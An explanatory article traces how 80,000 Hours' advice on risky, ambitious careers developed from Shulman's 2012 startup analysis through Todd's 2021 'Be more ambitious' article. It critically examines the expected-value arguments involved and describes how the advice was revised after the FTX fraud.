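# "Limit downsides, then target upsides": 80,000 Hours on ambitious and risky careers

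## How 80,000 Hours came to favour risky careers, 2011 to 2020

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, tells them first to guard against outcomes that would ruin them or harm others, and then to aim for a career that could go extremely well, even if it will probably fall short. The slogan in the current version of its article *Be more ambitious* is "limit downsides, then target upsides"; the 2021 version lacked the "then". An older article, *3 key career stages*, has "seek upsides", with a backup plan to "limit downsides". The 2026 career guide uses the phrase "Shoot for the stars".

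80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, according to its *Introduction* to the career guide. The organisation publishes articles, a podcast and a job board, and its advisers talk one-to-one with a small share of the people who apply. Most of its early readers were students or recent graduates, and more people in mid-career came later. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as they can with their time and money. According to *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide*, a survey of the movement found that 80,000 Hours had become the biggest way for people to discover effective altruism and get involved in it.

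80,000 Hours starts its reasoning about risk from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone can choose between a certain salary of $60,000 a year and a gamble with a 20% chance of $400,000 a year and an 80% chance of $10,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, $88,000, so a risk-neutral person, who chooses by expected value alone, would take it. Most people would sensibly refuse, because money has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar benefits a person less than the one before. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain salary of about $21,000. Refusing it is risk-averse, which means accepting a lower expected value in return for less spread or a better worst case.

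Suppose the same gamble is over lives saved instead of thousands of dollars. One project will certainly save 60 people. Another has a 20% chance of saving 400 and an 80% chance of saving 10, so it saves 88 in expectation. The four-hundredth life matters as much as the first, so someone who was right to refuse the gamble on a salary should accept it here. 80,000 Hours adopted this view, which is the more common one among philosophers, though some disagree. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, defends caution about how widely outcomes vary, for its own sake, even when returns do not diminish.

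### Sam, Google and the startup

In January 2012, Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to a choice of job in *Salary or startup?*, published by 80,000 Hours, which lists him as its Director of Careers Research at the time. His example is Sam, an imaginary software engineer at Google who earns well, gives part of his salary to charity and wonders whether to leave and start a company.

Shulman took the odds from two economists, Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, who had tracked thousands of American startups from the time they received venture capital, which is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. The average founding team's shares ended up being worth $9.2 million, but in two thirds of the companies the founders' shares were worth less than $1 million. About one company in eight brought its founders more than $10 million, and these companies produced over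 90% of all the founders' wealth. The top 2% produced about half.

Hall and Woodward then asked what guaranteed sum would be worth as much to the founders as this gamble. The answer depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of the next dollar; at 2 it cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth.

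| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Certain sum worth as much as the average team's gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | $9.2 million |
| 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $0.9 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million |

At a standard level of risk aversion, then, nine tenths of the value disappears.

Hall and Woodward's next paper, *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2008), found even worse outcomes for the typical founder. In records of 20,961 companies, 73% of startups paid their founders nothing. The mean payout was $4.4 million per founder, with about two founders per company. After allowing for the low salary that founders draw while they wait for a payout, they calculated that someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, less than $700,000 in savings and a $300,000 job on offer would do better to take the job. With $20 million in savings, the same person should prefer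 the startup, but the advantage would be worth only $1.3 million.

Shulman argued that most of this discount does not apply to donations. A tenth Ferrari adds little to its owner's life, whereas a tenth donation still vaccinates another child. As long as Sam's gifts are small beside the needs of the cause, he can value a certain $1,000 donation no more than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. So instead of giving $10,000 from his salary, he might promise to give away, say, half of whatever the company brings him above $10 million. His own risk-adjusted prospects stay about the same, because he would hardly have noticed the money he gives up, and the people he wants to help gain a great deal in expectation. In his post for 80,000 Hours, Shulman called this a "free lunch". He claimed only that it could decide the matter for someone already torn between the two options, and allowed that others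 will prefer stability or have skills that suit steadier professions.

This is a case for earning to give, which means taking higher-paid work to donate much of the income. The example is set up so that the downside is mild. If the company folds, Sam spends less for a while and goes back to software engineering. Shulman did not discuss the risk of the company itself doing harm.

The weak point is the sample, which includes only founders who had already raised venture money and leaves out everyone who quit a job and never got that far. Shulman noted this, and thought that once Sam allowed for it, a startup might be worth about as much to him personally as his salary. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, later estimated the missing stage in *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*. He guessed that an engineer good enough for Google has a 30% chance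 of raising venture money on each attempt, and that an attempt takes a year and a half. On average, it would therefore take five years to reach the start of the period that Hall and Woodward measured. Counting those years, a founder averages around $680,000 a year. A correction that 80,000 Hours added to Shulman's post in 2015 gives about $1.4 million, but for founders who already have the funding.

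The 30% may be generous. Tomasik cites Ryan Carey's estimate that between 0.2% and 4% of those who look for venture funding get it, though he thought it too low. He also marked down the largest payoffs, since most talented people can tell that they are not the next Mark Zuckerberg, and he assumed that even donations have diminishing returns once they reach many millions. On his default settings, founding a company still did slightly more good per hour of work than earning a salary, but other plausible settings reversed the result. Shulman argued that a donor should value the gamble more than a self-interested founder does, and that argument holds up well, but nobody had the numbers needed to tell whether Sam should leave Google.

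### Advice from people who had done well

Some years later 80,000 Hours asked people whose work it admired about risk, and published their replies anonymously in *Anonymous answers*. Most of the fourteen replies lean towards taking more risk. One interviewee gave a social explanation for why people take too little: a person who does a bit of good feels like a valued member of society, while someone with a one-in-twenty chance of a huge impact will probably waste their time. The interviewee expected too few people to try, because that prospect is unappealing even to those who accept the arithmetic.

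Several interviewees limited the advice to people who could afford to fail. One told young people not to be scared if they had a degree from a top university and family or friends who could support them. Another made exceptions for people in poor health or with a family to support. A third pointed out that working-class people are rare in effective altruism and that a high-risk path is frightening with nothing to fall back on. Views also differed by profession. An interviewee who had advised law students thought anyone hoping to influence "the halls of power" should be cautious, because credentials and connections count there. Another warned academics that they would struggle to return if they left the academic track.

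80,000 Hours warned readers that the answers were not its own views and that some contradicted its advice. The organisation also picked people with impressive careers, so it was unlikely to include anyone whose gamble had failed. One interviewee remarked that the fairly risk-neutral people they knew had done quite well, but this may reflect whom successful people know more than how such gambles usually end. The answers are experienced people's opinions and can't be used to estimate the average result of taking a risk.

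### Against keeping options open

Cautious people often follow a different rule: keep your options open. 80,000 Hours once gave this rule some support by recommending management consulting as a first job that leads almost anywhere. By March 2019 it had moved away from this. Michelle Hutchinson, who worked there, described the change in a comment on *The career and the community* (2019), an essay by Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety. She wrote that someone interested in policy should usually prefer a job at a top think tank to one in consulting. The think tank has nearly as much prestige, and the newcomer learns whether policy suits them while building knowledge and contacts they can use if it does.

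80,000 Hours made the fuller case in *3 key career stages*, part of a series it stopped updating in 2023. It argued that people who try to keep their options open tend to put off working out which path is best. They stay in jobs they do not want for the long term, often in consulting or professional services, to build career capital (the skills, connections, credentials and savings that improve later choices), or they settle for a middling path when they could have tried one that might be excellent. The organisation instead recommended researching the choice, making a best guess and committing to it for a few years, with a backup plan in case it failed. It saw keeping options open as just one way to limit the downside, and thought a backup plan was enough for most people.

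It kept one exception. If a person cannot yet choose between two paths, and can move from A to B but hardly ever from B to A, they should start with A. That fits the academic's warning in the interviews.

The case is based on what advisers had seen in the people they talked to, and the article has no figures on how either group fared. It is persuasive mainly because someone who spends three years in a job they never meant to keep learns little about the job they want. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, *Making your plan and putting it into action*, still advises readers who are unsure to explore until they have a reasonable guess and then place a bet.

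### The complaints of 2019

People need to know roughly what their chances are before they can judge whether a risk is worth taking, and in early 2019 it became clear that many people in the effective altruism movement had badly misjudged theirs. In February a pseudonymous writer posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the movement's forum. The writer had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In twelve months they had applied for 20 positions, nearly all at effective altruism organisations, and received no offers. The applications had taken seven or eight weeks of full-time work. The writer had heard so often that the movement was short of talent that they expected to find a job easily. If they had known the odds, they would probably have explored other paths sooner.

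Others replied with similar stories. One commenter, who did find a position, could search for so long only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Those resources limited the downside before the search began, and the commenter thought the movement was losing people without such support. The manager of a 2018 hiring round at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, said that his organisation had turned away many applicants with impressive records because it could not absorb them.

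An 80,000 Hours staff member, Howie, answered in the same thread that the phrase "talent gaps" had caused a lot of confusion and that this was partly the organisation's fault. The most pressing problems lacked people with very specific skills, rather than able people in general. The organisation had published a clarification the previous November, but by then the applicant had spent most of the year applying.

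Ngo's essay followed in March. He liked "hits-based giving", in which a funder backs many projects and expects a few large successes to make up for the failures, but he worried about the people working on those projects. Unlike a funder, who can spread money over many projects, a person has one career, and if it turns out to be a miss, Ngo wrote, "that sucks for you". This is worse in a community that gives people status according to how much good they do, because those who fail also lose standing among their friends. He thought such a community pushes its members towards the socially safe choice, which in 2019 was a job at an effective altruist organisation.

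He wanted a community built around moonshots to make clear that people are still welcome if their projects achieve little, and to honour ordinary contributions such as giving 10% of one's income. He also thought most members should spend their first years building career capital elsewhere. He still favoured ambitious aims. For example, he hoped the World Bank would have senior executives who shared the movement's values, and he pointed out that people could find out whether they had a chance after a couple of years on that track.

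Hutchinson agreed that people should think about their impact over decades and that the vast majority of the best roles lay outside the movement's own organisations. But she worried that readers would stop applying to those organisations, even though applying takes little effort compared with how valuable a good job there could be. She said new graduates should expect to apply for tens of jobs. She also said it was hard to get a single public message about the odds right, because she had met people who thought AI safety would be easy to enter and then struggled, and others who thought it hopeless, applied only after strong encouragement and went on to excel. Ngo answered that social pressure already pushed committed members towards a few jobs, so the community's default advice should push in the other direction. Hutchinson did not discuss who bears the consequences when a very ambitious project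 fails.

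## The 2021 case for aiming high once the downside is limited

In November 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the organisation's fullest answer to the worry about people whose ambitious plans fail. In *Be more ambitious* he told readers to set up their lives so that they can afford to fail, and then to aim as high as they can. He turned this into a procedure with four steps:

1. List the longer-term career paths within reach.
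2. For each path, picture how much good it would do if it went really well. Todd called this the upside scenario, meaning roughly the best 5% or 10% of possible outcomes.
3. Picture each path going badly. Change or drop any that could do serious harm to the person taking it or to the world.
4. Among the paths that remain, seriously consider the one with the best upside scenario.

The third step has to come before the fourth because the case for pursuing upsides fails when a project could do about as much harm as good. Todd recommended avoiding such projects most of the time. A startup investor can lose only the money they put in, but someone trying to improve the world can make it worse.

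He gave four reasons for aiming high. The first was that people learn most from trying paths they are unsure about, an idea that became central to the 2026 career guide. The others were that good adds up differently from personal happiness, that a few great successes account for much of what a field achieves, and that most institutions avoid long shots.

### A 10% chance of saving 200 people

Todd extended the reasoning Shulman had applied to Sam's donations to a whole career. Saving lives does not have diminishing returns the way money and friends do, so a 10% chance of saving 200 people (20 in expectation) is better than a 90% chance of saving 10 (nine in expectation).

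The drawback is that nine out of ten people who take the long shot save nobody. Todd replied that if thousands of readers pursued projects with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed. This requires a fair number of people. If ten people try, the chance that they all fail is about one in three, but if fifty try, it is about one in 200. Even then, the projects have to succeed or fail independently. If all fifty depend on the same donor, they may all fail together.

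Todd also compared a certain $10 million with a 2% chance of $10 billion. Anyone who planned to keep the money would take the $10 million. For a donor, he wrote, the gamble is about 20 times better, because its expected value is $200 million. That is true only if the ten-billionth dollar does as much good as the first. If the average dollar did a twentieth as much good in the $10 billion as in the $10 million, the two options would be equal. Todd wrote that people who want to do good should not be completely risk-neutral, because charitable money also has diminishing returns on a large enough scale and because one donor's investments tend to rise and fall with those of other donors. He still thought they should take much more risk than normal. This is reasonable for most readers, because few will ever control enough money to use up the good opportunities in their field. It applied less well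 to his most prominent example, the billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Habiba Islam, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, discussed it with Spencer Greenberg (2022) on his podcast, in *Ambition and expected value at extremes*. He asked whether someone with a one-in-a-million chance of building a time machine should try, given how much good a time machine could do. Islam said that if the odds were really that good, she might want a million people to try, but she suspected they were far worse. She also described Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a person's wallet and threatens to cause an enormous amount of suffering if refused. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can keep raising the amount of suffering until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Islam knew of no satisfactory solution. She suggested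 that in practice people could ignore probabilities below some tiny threshold, though she admitted that any threshold is close to arbitrary.

Greenberg was comfortable with maximising expected value if the chance of success was at least about 1% and the person would have several more attempts. Todd's 10% examples are well above that 1% threshold. But nearly everyone would fall below it for some of the achievements he told readers to consider, such as winning a Nobel Prize or becoming prime minister.

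### When the best case is a good guide

Todd argued that in fields like research and entrepreneurship, the most successful people often produce a large share of the total impact. Most of the expected value of entering such a field therefore comes from the chance of being one of them. Hall and Woodward's startup founders are an example.

Todd said the value of the upside has to be adjusted for how likely it is, but the fourth step of his procedure compares only how good the upsides are. The table uses made-up units of good to show what can go wrong.

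| Path | Best tenth of outcomes | Other nine tenths | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Modest long shot | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Spectacular long shot | 300 | 0 | 30 |

Someone following the fourth step would choose either long shot over the steady job, even though the modest one does half as much good as the job in expectation and only the spectacular one does more. The path with the better upside has the higher expected value only if its lead in the best tenth of outcomes is more than nine times its shortfall in the rest. The modest long shot leads by 80 and falls short by 20, so it would need a lead of more than 180.

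The procedure therefore works well for choosing between two startups that will both probably fail, because nearly all the value of each lies in its best outcomes, but it works badly for choosing between one of those startups and a job that reliably does a fair amount of good. Todd suggested that people could still aim for high upsides when they had no idea of the probabilities, but that is when it is hardest to notice that they are using the procedure for the wrong kind of choice.

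How much results vary across a profession also differs from how much they could vary for one person. Suppose the top 1% of scientists make half of the important discoveries. A new student we know little about might reasonably hope for a 1% chance of joining them. A scientist with fifteen years of middling results has a much smaller chance, even though the profession is just as unequal. Todd recommended thinking about great outcomes "on the chance it is possible for you", and by mid-career that chance is often fairly clear.

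He took the argument further, to what he called a "dizzying implication". If our actions would matter far more in one possible future than in the others, it can be best to act as if that future will happen. His example was the idea that the 21st century is the most important in history. If someone gives this a 10% chance, and their plans for one future would be useless in the other, they should plan for the most important century if their work would matter more than nine times as much in it as in an ordinary one. If their work would matter only five times as much, they should plan for an ordinary century.

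### Do institutions avoid long shots?

Todd argued that ambitious paths attract fewer rivals than they should. He thought, for instance, that founding a nonprofit with a budget of $100 million might not be ten times harder than founding one with $10 million. To explain why, he described a government official who funds programmes that each have a 10% chance of an amazing result. If five in a row fail, the official will probably be out of a job, and if one succeeds, the reward may be some praise and a modest raise. Five such programmes will all fail 59% of the time, even if every one was a good bet, so officials who understand this will fund safer things.

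His evidence was *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2011 study of medical research by the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. They looked at scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private institute that tolerates early failure and gives long awards with much freedom. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, mostly pays for specific projects, and in the economists' view it is less forgiving of failure when grants come up for renewal.

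The study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for measurable differences between the groups, such as earlier publications and funding, it found that an appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and the number of papers among the 1% most cited by 96%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics also changed more, judging by their papers' keywords. This combination of more hits and more flops is what one would expect if the scientists had started to take bigger risks.

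The science blog Nintil was suspicious of the effect because it was so large. Howard Hughes had chosen its scientists by interviewing candidates and looking for those who already had a big success of their own. Before their appointments, these scientists had on average published 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group, and by the end of their careers the ratio was about 2.7. Adjusting for publications and grants can't account for whatever the interviewers noticed that never appeared in a publication record. Nintil also pointed out that the scientists began their awards decades ago and that the economists had understated how long typical NIH grants last.

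Azoulay and colleagues provide decent evidence that elite scientists take more risks, and have more big successes, when their funder is patient. They did not study people choosing careers or measure how many people compete for long shots. If anything, their result supports the "limit downsides" half of Todd's slogan. According to Nintil, a Howard Hughes scientist whose award is not renewed gets two years of money to wind down, so the funder has already limited the downside, which nobody does for most people who leave a job to start a charity.

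If governments and foundations neglect long shots, anyone attempting one will also have more trouble finding money for it. Some long shots also attract many competitors, such as becoming a professor, film director or member of parliament, so it is safer to count the competitors for a particular path than to assume there are few because success is unlikely.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

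80,000 Hours later updated the article with an objection based on regression to the mean, which applies even to someone with no particular bias. Suppose ten careers would each do 10 units of good, and a person investigating them overestimates five by 5 units and underestimates the other five by the same amount. Five careers now appear to be worth 15, but whichever of those the person picks will turn out to be worth 10. The errors cancel out across the whole list, but the person chooses from the top, where the overestimates are.

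Careers differ in value, so the one that looks best is usually better than average, though not as good as it looks. The less reliable an estimate is, the further it should be lowered toward the average. Suppose careers of the kinds someone is considering do 10 units of good on average. One long shot appears to be worth 30, but the evidence is so thin that only half of its apparent lead over the average is likely to be real, so a better estimate is 20. A familiar job appears to be worth 24, and nine tenths of its lead is likely to be real, which makes it worth about 22.6, more than the long shot.

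This matters for Todd's procedure because the upside scenario is usually what people know least about in a career. Someone considering medicine can ask dozens of doctors what an ordinary week is like, but few people have founded a successful institute. The correction is a reason to look up how similar attempts went and to distrust a long shot whose estimated value is only slightly higher than the alternative's. When both paths are equally uncertain, the correction shrinks both estimates by the same proportion, so their order stays the same and the safe option is not favoured.

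### Basketball players and jugglers

Todd opened his article with a warning about overconfidence. More than 75% of the players surveyed in Division I, the top level of American college basketball, thought they would turn professional, but only 2% did. He calculated that they had overestimated their chances by a factor of more than 37.

The comparison is misleading. The survey came from the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), and the reporter Jake New (2015) gave the figures as 76% and 1.2% in *A Long Shot*. The 76% were players who thought a professional career at least "somewhat likely", which is weaker than expecting one. The 1.2% were college players whom National Basketball Association (NBA) teams would draft. New wrote that the players' hopes were also about the NBA, but a later round of the survey asked about becoming a "professional and/or Olympic athlete" (NCAA, 2019),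 which includes playing for a club in Spain or Turkey.

Many players do end up at such clubs. According to the NCAA's *Estimated probability of competing in professional athletics*, updated in March 2026, NBA teams drafted 3.4% of the Division I men who were eligible in 2024, but an estimated 52% of that group played professionally somewhere in their first year after college. In the latest survey, reported in Barr-Redmond's *Student-athletes report strong confidence in career readiness, future opportunities*, 78% of Division I men thought a professional or Olympic career at least somewhat likely. The players may be too hopeful, but the figure to compare with 78% is the 52% who played professionally, not the 3.4% who were drafted, and even those two figures do not cover exactly the same players. Someone attracted to a glamorous career should still look up how many people succeed and check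 what counts as success.

Psychologists have found the opposite error too. Moore and Small (2007) noted that people consistently rate themselves below average at, for example, juggling and coping with the death of a loved one, and think they are less likely than average to live past 100. Success is rare in all these cases. One explanation is that people think about how hard they find something and forget that everyone else finds it hard too. In a 2022 replication of the "below-average effect", participants who answered the original questions rated themselves above average at all four easy skills and below average at three of the four hard ones.

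*When should you settle in your career?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, uses this research as a reason to aim higher. It argues that people tend to underestimate how good they are, compared with others, at hard things such as founding an organisation or becoming an expert in cybersecurity. But a note to the chapter cites a 2008 review by the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy, who found that people are overconfident when they estimate probabilities. A person can underrate her ability and still overrate her chances. For example, an applicant who is better than 80% of her rivals might consider herself average, but also believe that an average applicant has a one in four chance of getting the job, when the employer hires one in twenty.

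So the research on hard tasks helps people who know the odds but hold back because they assume everyone else is better. They should apply more often. It does not help people who have never checked the odds, like the medical graduate in 2019 who believed that effective altruist organisations were desperate for staff. Todd thought that underconfidence was the bigger danger for people who want to do good, and he may be right about those he advised, but he gave no figures. The psychologists also did not test whether people who underrate their juggling ability choose careers that are too modest.

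For many decisions, people can gauge their chances of success with little effort. Todd observed that someone who applies for a grant and does not get it has lost only a little time. Sending applications lets underconfident people test their ability, and lets overconfident people do so before giving up a salary. People need a much better idea of the odds before spending five years on a single project.

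### Being able to fail

Todd had two reasons for limiting personal risks first. People can reasonably be cautious about their own happiness and about anyone who depends on them for money. They will also do more good over a lifetime if they can "stay in the game". If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, making five attempts instead of one raises the chance of succeeding at least once to 41%. This assumes a failure does not make the next attempt harder, which is why Todd was most concerned about lasting damage to a person's health or reputation.

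He recommended building up savings, looking after physical and mental health, and acquiring career capital, for example by learning skills or finding good mentors, so that there is other work to return to. He advised readers comparing paths to imagine the worst 10% of outcomes for each and ask what failure would be like. He thought they would often find that their life would still be fine. If they found a serious risk, he said they should try to change the plan, usually by adding a backup, and drop the path if they could not make the risk acceptable. He also told them to investigate any remaining unease, in case they had missed something.

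Considering the worst tenth of outcomes is useful, but people can easily picture a typical bad year and overlook something rarer. A founder might imagine the company closing and a few months of job hunting, but miss a 2% chance of personal bankruptcy, which also belongs to the worst tenth and may matter more than everything else in it. The exercise is therefore safer if people also ask what the worst plausible outcome is.

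Todd's example of a careful risk-taker was Bill Gates, who dropped out of Harvard to start Microsoft. Gates had made sure he could go back if the company failed, and his upper-middle-class family gave him further security. Todd concluded that starting Microsoft "didn't involve much risk at all". A student without that kind of family can still ask the university for leave before quitting, but would need another way to pay the rent.

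## How the collapse of FTX changed the advice, 2022 to 2023

The most prominent success story in Todd's 2021 article was Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance to earn to give and then co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Todd wrote that several thousand people had changed careers because of 80,000 Hours, and that one of them was already a billionaire and probably the richest person under 30 in the world. He acknowledged that Bankman-Fried was extremely talented and came from a privileged background, but thought aiming high had been critical to his success. He asked readers what would happen if they also took the possibility of wild success seriously.

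Bankman-Fried's own advice was more extreme. In a talk to the effective altruism group at Stanford University, he said that if people earning to give thought they had more than a 30% chance of reaching their target, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough. He thought the right plan would often have a median donation of zero or close to it. That makes sense if most donated money comes from a few enormous fortunes. But a low chance of success isn't evidence that a plan is good, since bad plans usually fail too.

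In April 2022 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview with Sam Bankman-Fried. He said he already had a successful trading firm, Alameda Research, when he started FTX, and that he gave FTX only a 20% chance of success. Nobody else at the firm was as optimistic. The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed with the approach and said that when it comes to doing good, "you kind of want to just be risk neutral". Wiblin said that staking $10 billion on a coin flip for $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist, though he added that it might be only an even bet. Bankman-Fried thought the world could absorb at least $100 billion before donors risked running out of good uses for it. When Wiblin asked how much he would eventually give away, Bankman-Fried put the chance of it being under $1 billion at between 1% and 10%.

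FTX collapsed in November 2022. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Bankman-Fried had assured customers that their money was safe while he spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments, and he had falsified records to hide this. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

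*Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried to earn to give and had celebrated his apparent success. The organisation began removing the praise from its site, and later removed links to his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, which it had recommended as a place to work or apply for funding. *Our mistakes* called featuring him a mistake that the organisation deeply regretted, and reported that it had changed how it vets such stories.

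### A certain $1 billion or a 10% chance of $15 billion

Wiblin's notes for the podcast episode included a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and having a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. He wrote that a donor should take whichever had the higher expected value, and called this approach "totally rational".

If returns are linear, so that the last dollar does as much good as the first, the gamble is worth $1.5 billion and is clearly the better choice. A common alternative is to assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of a cause's funding does the same amount of good. The gamble's value then depends on how much money the cause already has from other donors. The table shows the guaranteed donation that would do as much good as the gamble.

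| Money the cause already has | Certain donation worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| $3.75 billion | $0.65 billion |
| $11.5 billion | $1.00 billion |
| $15 billion | $1.08 billion |
| $20 billion | $1.15 billion |
| $60 billion | $1.35 billion |
| Any amount, if returns are linear | $1.50 billion |

So the gamble is better than the certain $1 billion only if other donors have committed more than about $11.5 billion. A small cause would have to spend much of a $15 billion windfall on weaker projects, whereas a large one could spend it with less loss of quality.

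After the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the notes, Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, agreed that returns to money are not linear on this scale. He estimated that $15 billion would multiply the funding for Bankman-Fried's favourite causes by between two and five. This implies that other donors had between $3.75 billion and $15 billion, so logarithmic returns could support either the certain $1 billion or the gamble on $15 billion. Wiblin leaned towards the certain $1 billion. He would gamble if the choice were between $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million, because $15 million would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he cared about.

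Misha Yagudin, a commenter on Wiblin's post, still defended the larger gamble. He estimated that the effective altruism movement had about $60 billion when the interview came out and $20 billion after the crash. If returns are logarithmic, the gamble is the better choice at both figures. He also argued that the certain $1 billion is better only if an extra $15 billion would cut the good done by each further dollar to about a third. The two options are equal when the average dollar of the $15 billion does two thirds as much good as the average dollar of the $1 billion. If effectiveness falls linearly, the last dollar then does roughly a third as much good as the first. Yagudin doubted that it would fall so far. Wiblin had estimated only that the last grant would do less than half as much good as the first, and he replied that there was a plausible case for both options.

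Yagudin's totals cover the whole movement, including money for global health, so Wiblin's lower range fits Bankman-Fried's favourite causes better. Wiblin also had two reasons for caution that do not depend on the exact curve. The first, which Todd had also given, is that donors tend to lose money at the same time, for example in a recession. The second is that people build organisations and careers around a foundation's money. If the foundation gambles everything and loses, they may have to abandon work half-finished, which can leave a field worse off than if the foundation had never started.

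Another commenter, "pseudonym", asked Wiblin whether he had always held these views and, if so, why he had published something he considered "severely misguided" for the sake of simplicity, and what else 80,000 Hours had simplified in this way. Wiblin answered that he had long held them, and that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in terms of expected value, not maximising expected dollars. He explained that colleagues rarely checked the notes for podcast episodes but reviewed articles much more closely. He said he had been thinking of the more than 99.9% of listeners who would never control billions, and had assumed that the few who did would have advisers. He also said he had "screwed up a bunch" about the episode.

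The explanation is reasonable for ordinary listeners, but Wiblin was talking to one of the few people who did control billions, and he did not ask what would happen to others if the bets failed. The commenter pointed out that the interview had also lacked the subtlety missing from the notes.

### Doubling or losing everything

A donor who takes a gamble once may be tempted to repeat it. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about an extreme case, in an interview published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing, and suggested that this would end with nothing left. After some caveats about the set-up, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead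 lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Suppose someone stakes their whole fortune on each bet at the same odds, with a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises their expected wealth by 2%, and ten bets raise it by about 22%. But they keep anything only if they win all ten, and the chance of that is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. If they do, they have 1,024 times what they started with, which is why their expected wealth rises even though they are almost certain to be ruined.

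Diminishing returns make repeatedly staking everything a bad strategy for a donor. If returns are logarithmic and there are no other donors, the best stake at these odds is 2% of the fortune each time, and ten losses in a row would cost only about 18% of it. Todd's case for long shots also relied on many readers making separate bets, and a single donor who keeps staking everything lacks that protection.

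Diminishing returns to money do not answer Cowen, though, because in his game value itself doubles. Bankman-Fried felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about welfare, and someone who holds that view should keep playing. To refuse, they would have to put a limit on how valuable an outcome can be, or accept some risk aversion about value itself, as Buchak does.

### Whom the backup plans protected

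In November 2022 Vipul Naik, who disclosed indirect links to Bankman-Fried and his companies, criticised how 80,000 Hours had discussed failure. Todd's 2021 advice on backup plans was about the risk-taker's own savings, health and ability to go back to Harvard. Naik objected that it offered nothing comparable for customers, employees and investors, or for charities that had come to depend on a donor.

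Bankruptcy widens this gap. It limits what a founder can lose, and any further losses fall on the creditors, as Robert Jones, another commenter on Wiblin's post, observed. Suppose a founder has $1 billion of their own, takes $8 billion from customers and stakes it all on a bet with a 45% chance of doubling the money. If the bet succeeds, the founder repays the customers and is $9 billion richer. If it fails, the founder loses $1 billion and the customers lose $8 billion. On average, the founder gains $3.5 billion, but the founder and customers together lose $0.9 billion. A donor who counts only what they will have left to give away would take this bet.

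Naik also noted that companies usually become more cautious as they grow, partly because their owners have more to lose. He thought growth had done less to make FTX cautious because Bankman-Fried believed that the value of money to an altruist was nearly linear. To Bankman-Fried, a bet that looked favourable when the company was worth $5 million would look much the same at $5 billion. Naik wanted effective altruists to be more careful about applying the basic case for taking risks, but he did not reject it.

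### How the article changed

In May 2023, 80,000 Hours described what it had changed. It stood by the vast majority of its advice and still believed that many people undervalued ambition, but it now considered it more important to emphasise the dangers. Its staff thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to embrace "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions that brought FTX down. They therefore toned down talk of maximising across the site and added him to the advice on earning to give as a negative example. They also gave more attention to character and to the accountability of influential people. *Be more ambitious* was among the articles they changed most.

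| Part of *Be more ambitious* | 2021 | Present version |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | "limit downsides, target upsides" | "limit downsides, then target upsides" |
| Bankman-Fried | Main success story | Not mentioned |
| First downside discussed | Being unable to try again | Harm to the world |
| Advice about impact | "maximise your impact" | "be ambitious about your impact" |
| Reasons against aiming high | No separate list | A list of counterarguments |

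The list begins with regression to the mean. In it, 80,000 Hours also warns that focusing on upsides can make big risks feel more justified, that aiming high and achieving little may demotivate people, and that power may corrupt those who succeed, especially in finance and politics. 80,000 Hours no longer suggests that readers aim to become billionaires.

Todd's 2021 remark that the risk in a startup is normally capped no longer appears either. It fairly describes a software company with a few investors, but not an exchange that holds billions of dollars of its customers' money.

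80,000 Hours has edited the page since 2023, so the collapse of FTX may not explain every difference. For example, the page now uses Open Philanthropy's newer name, Coefficient Giving.

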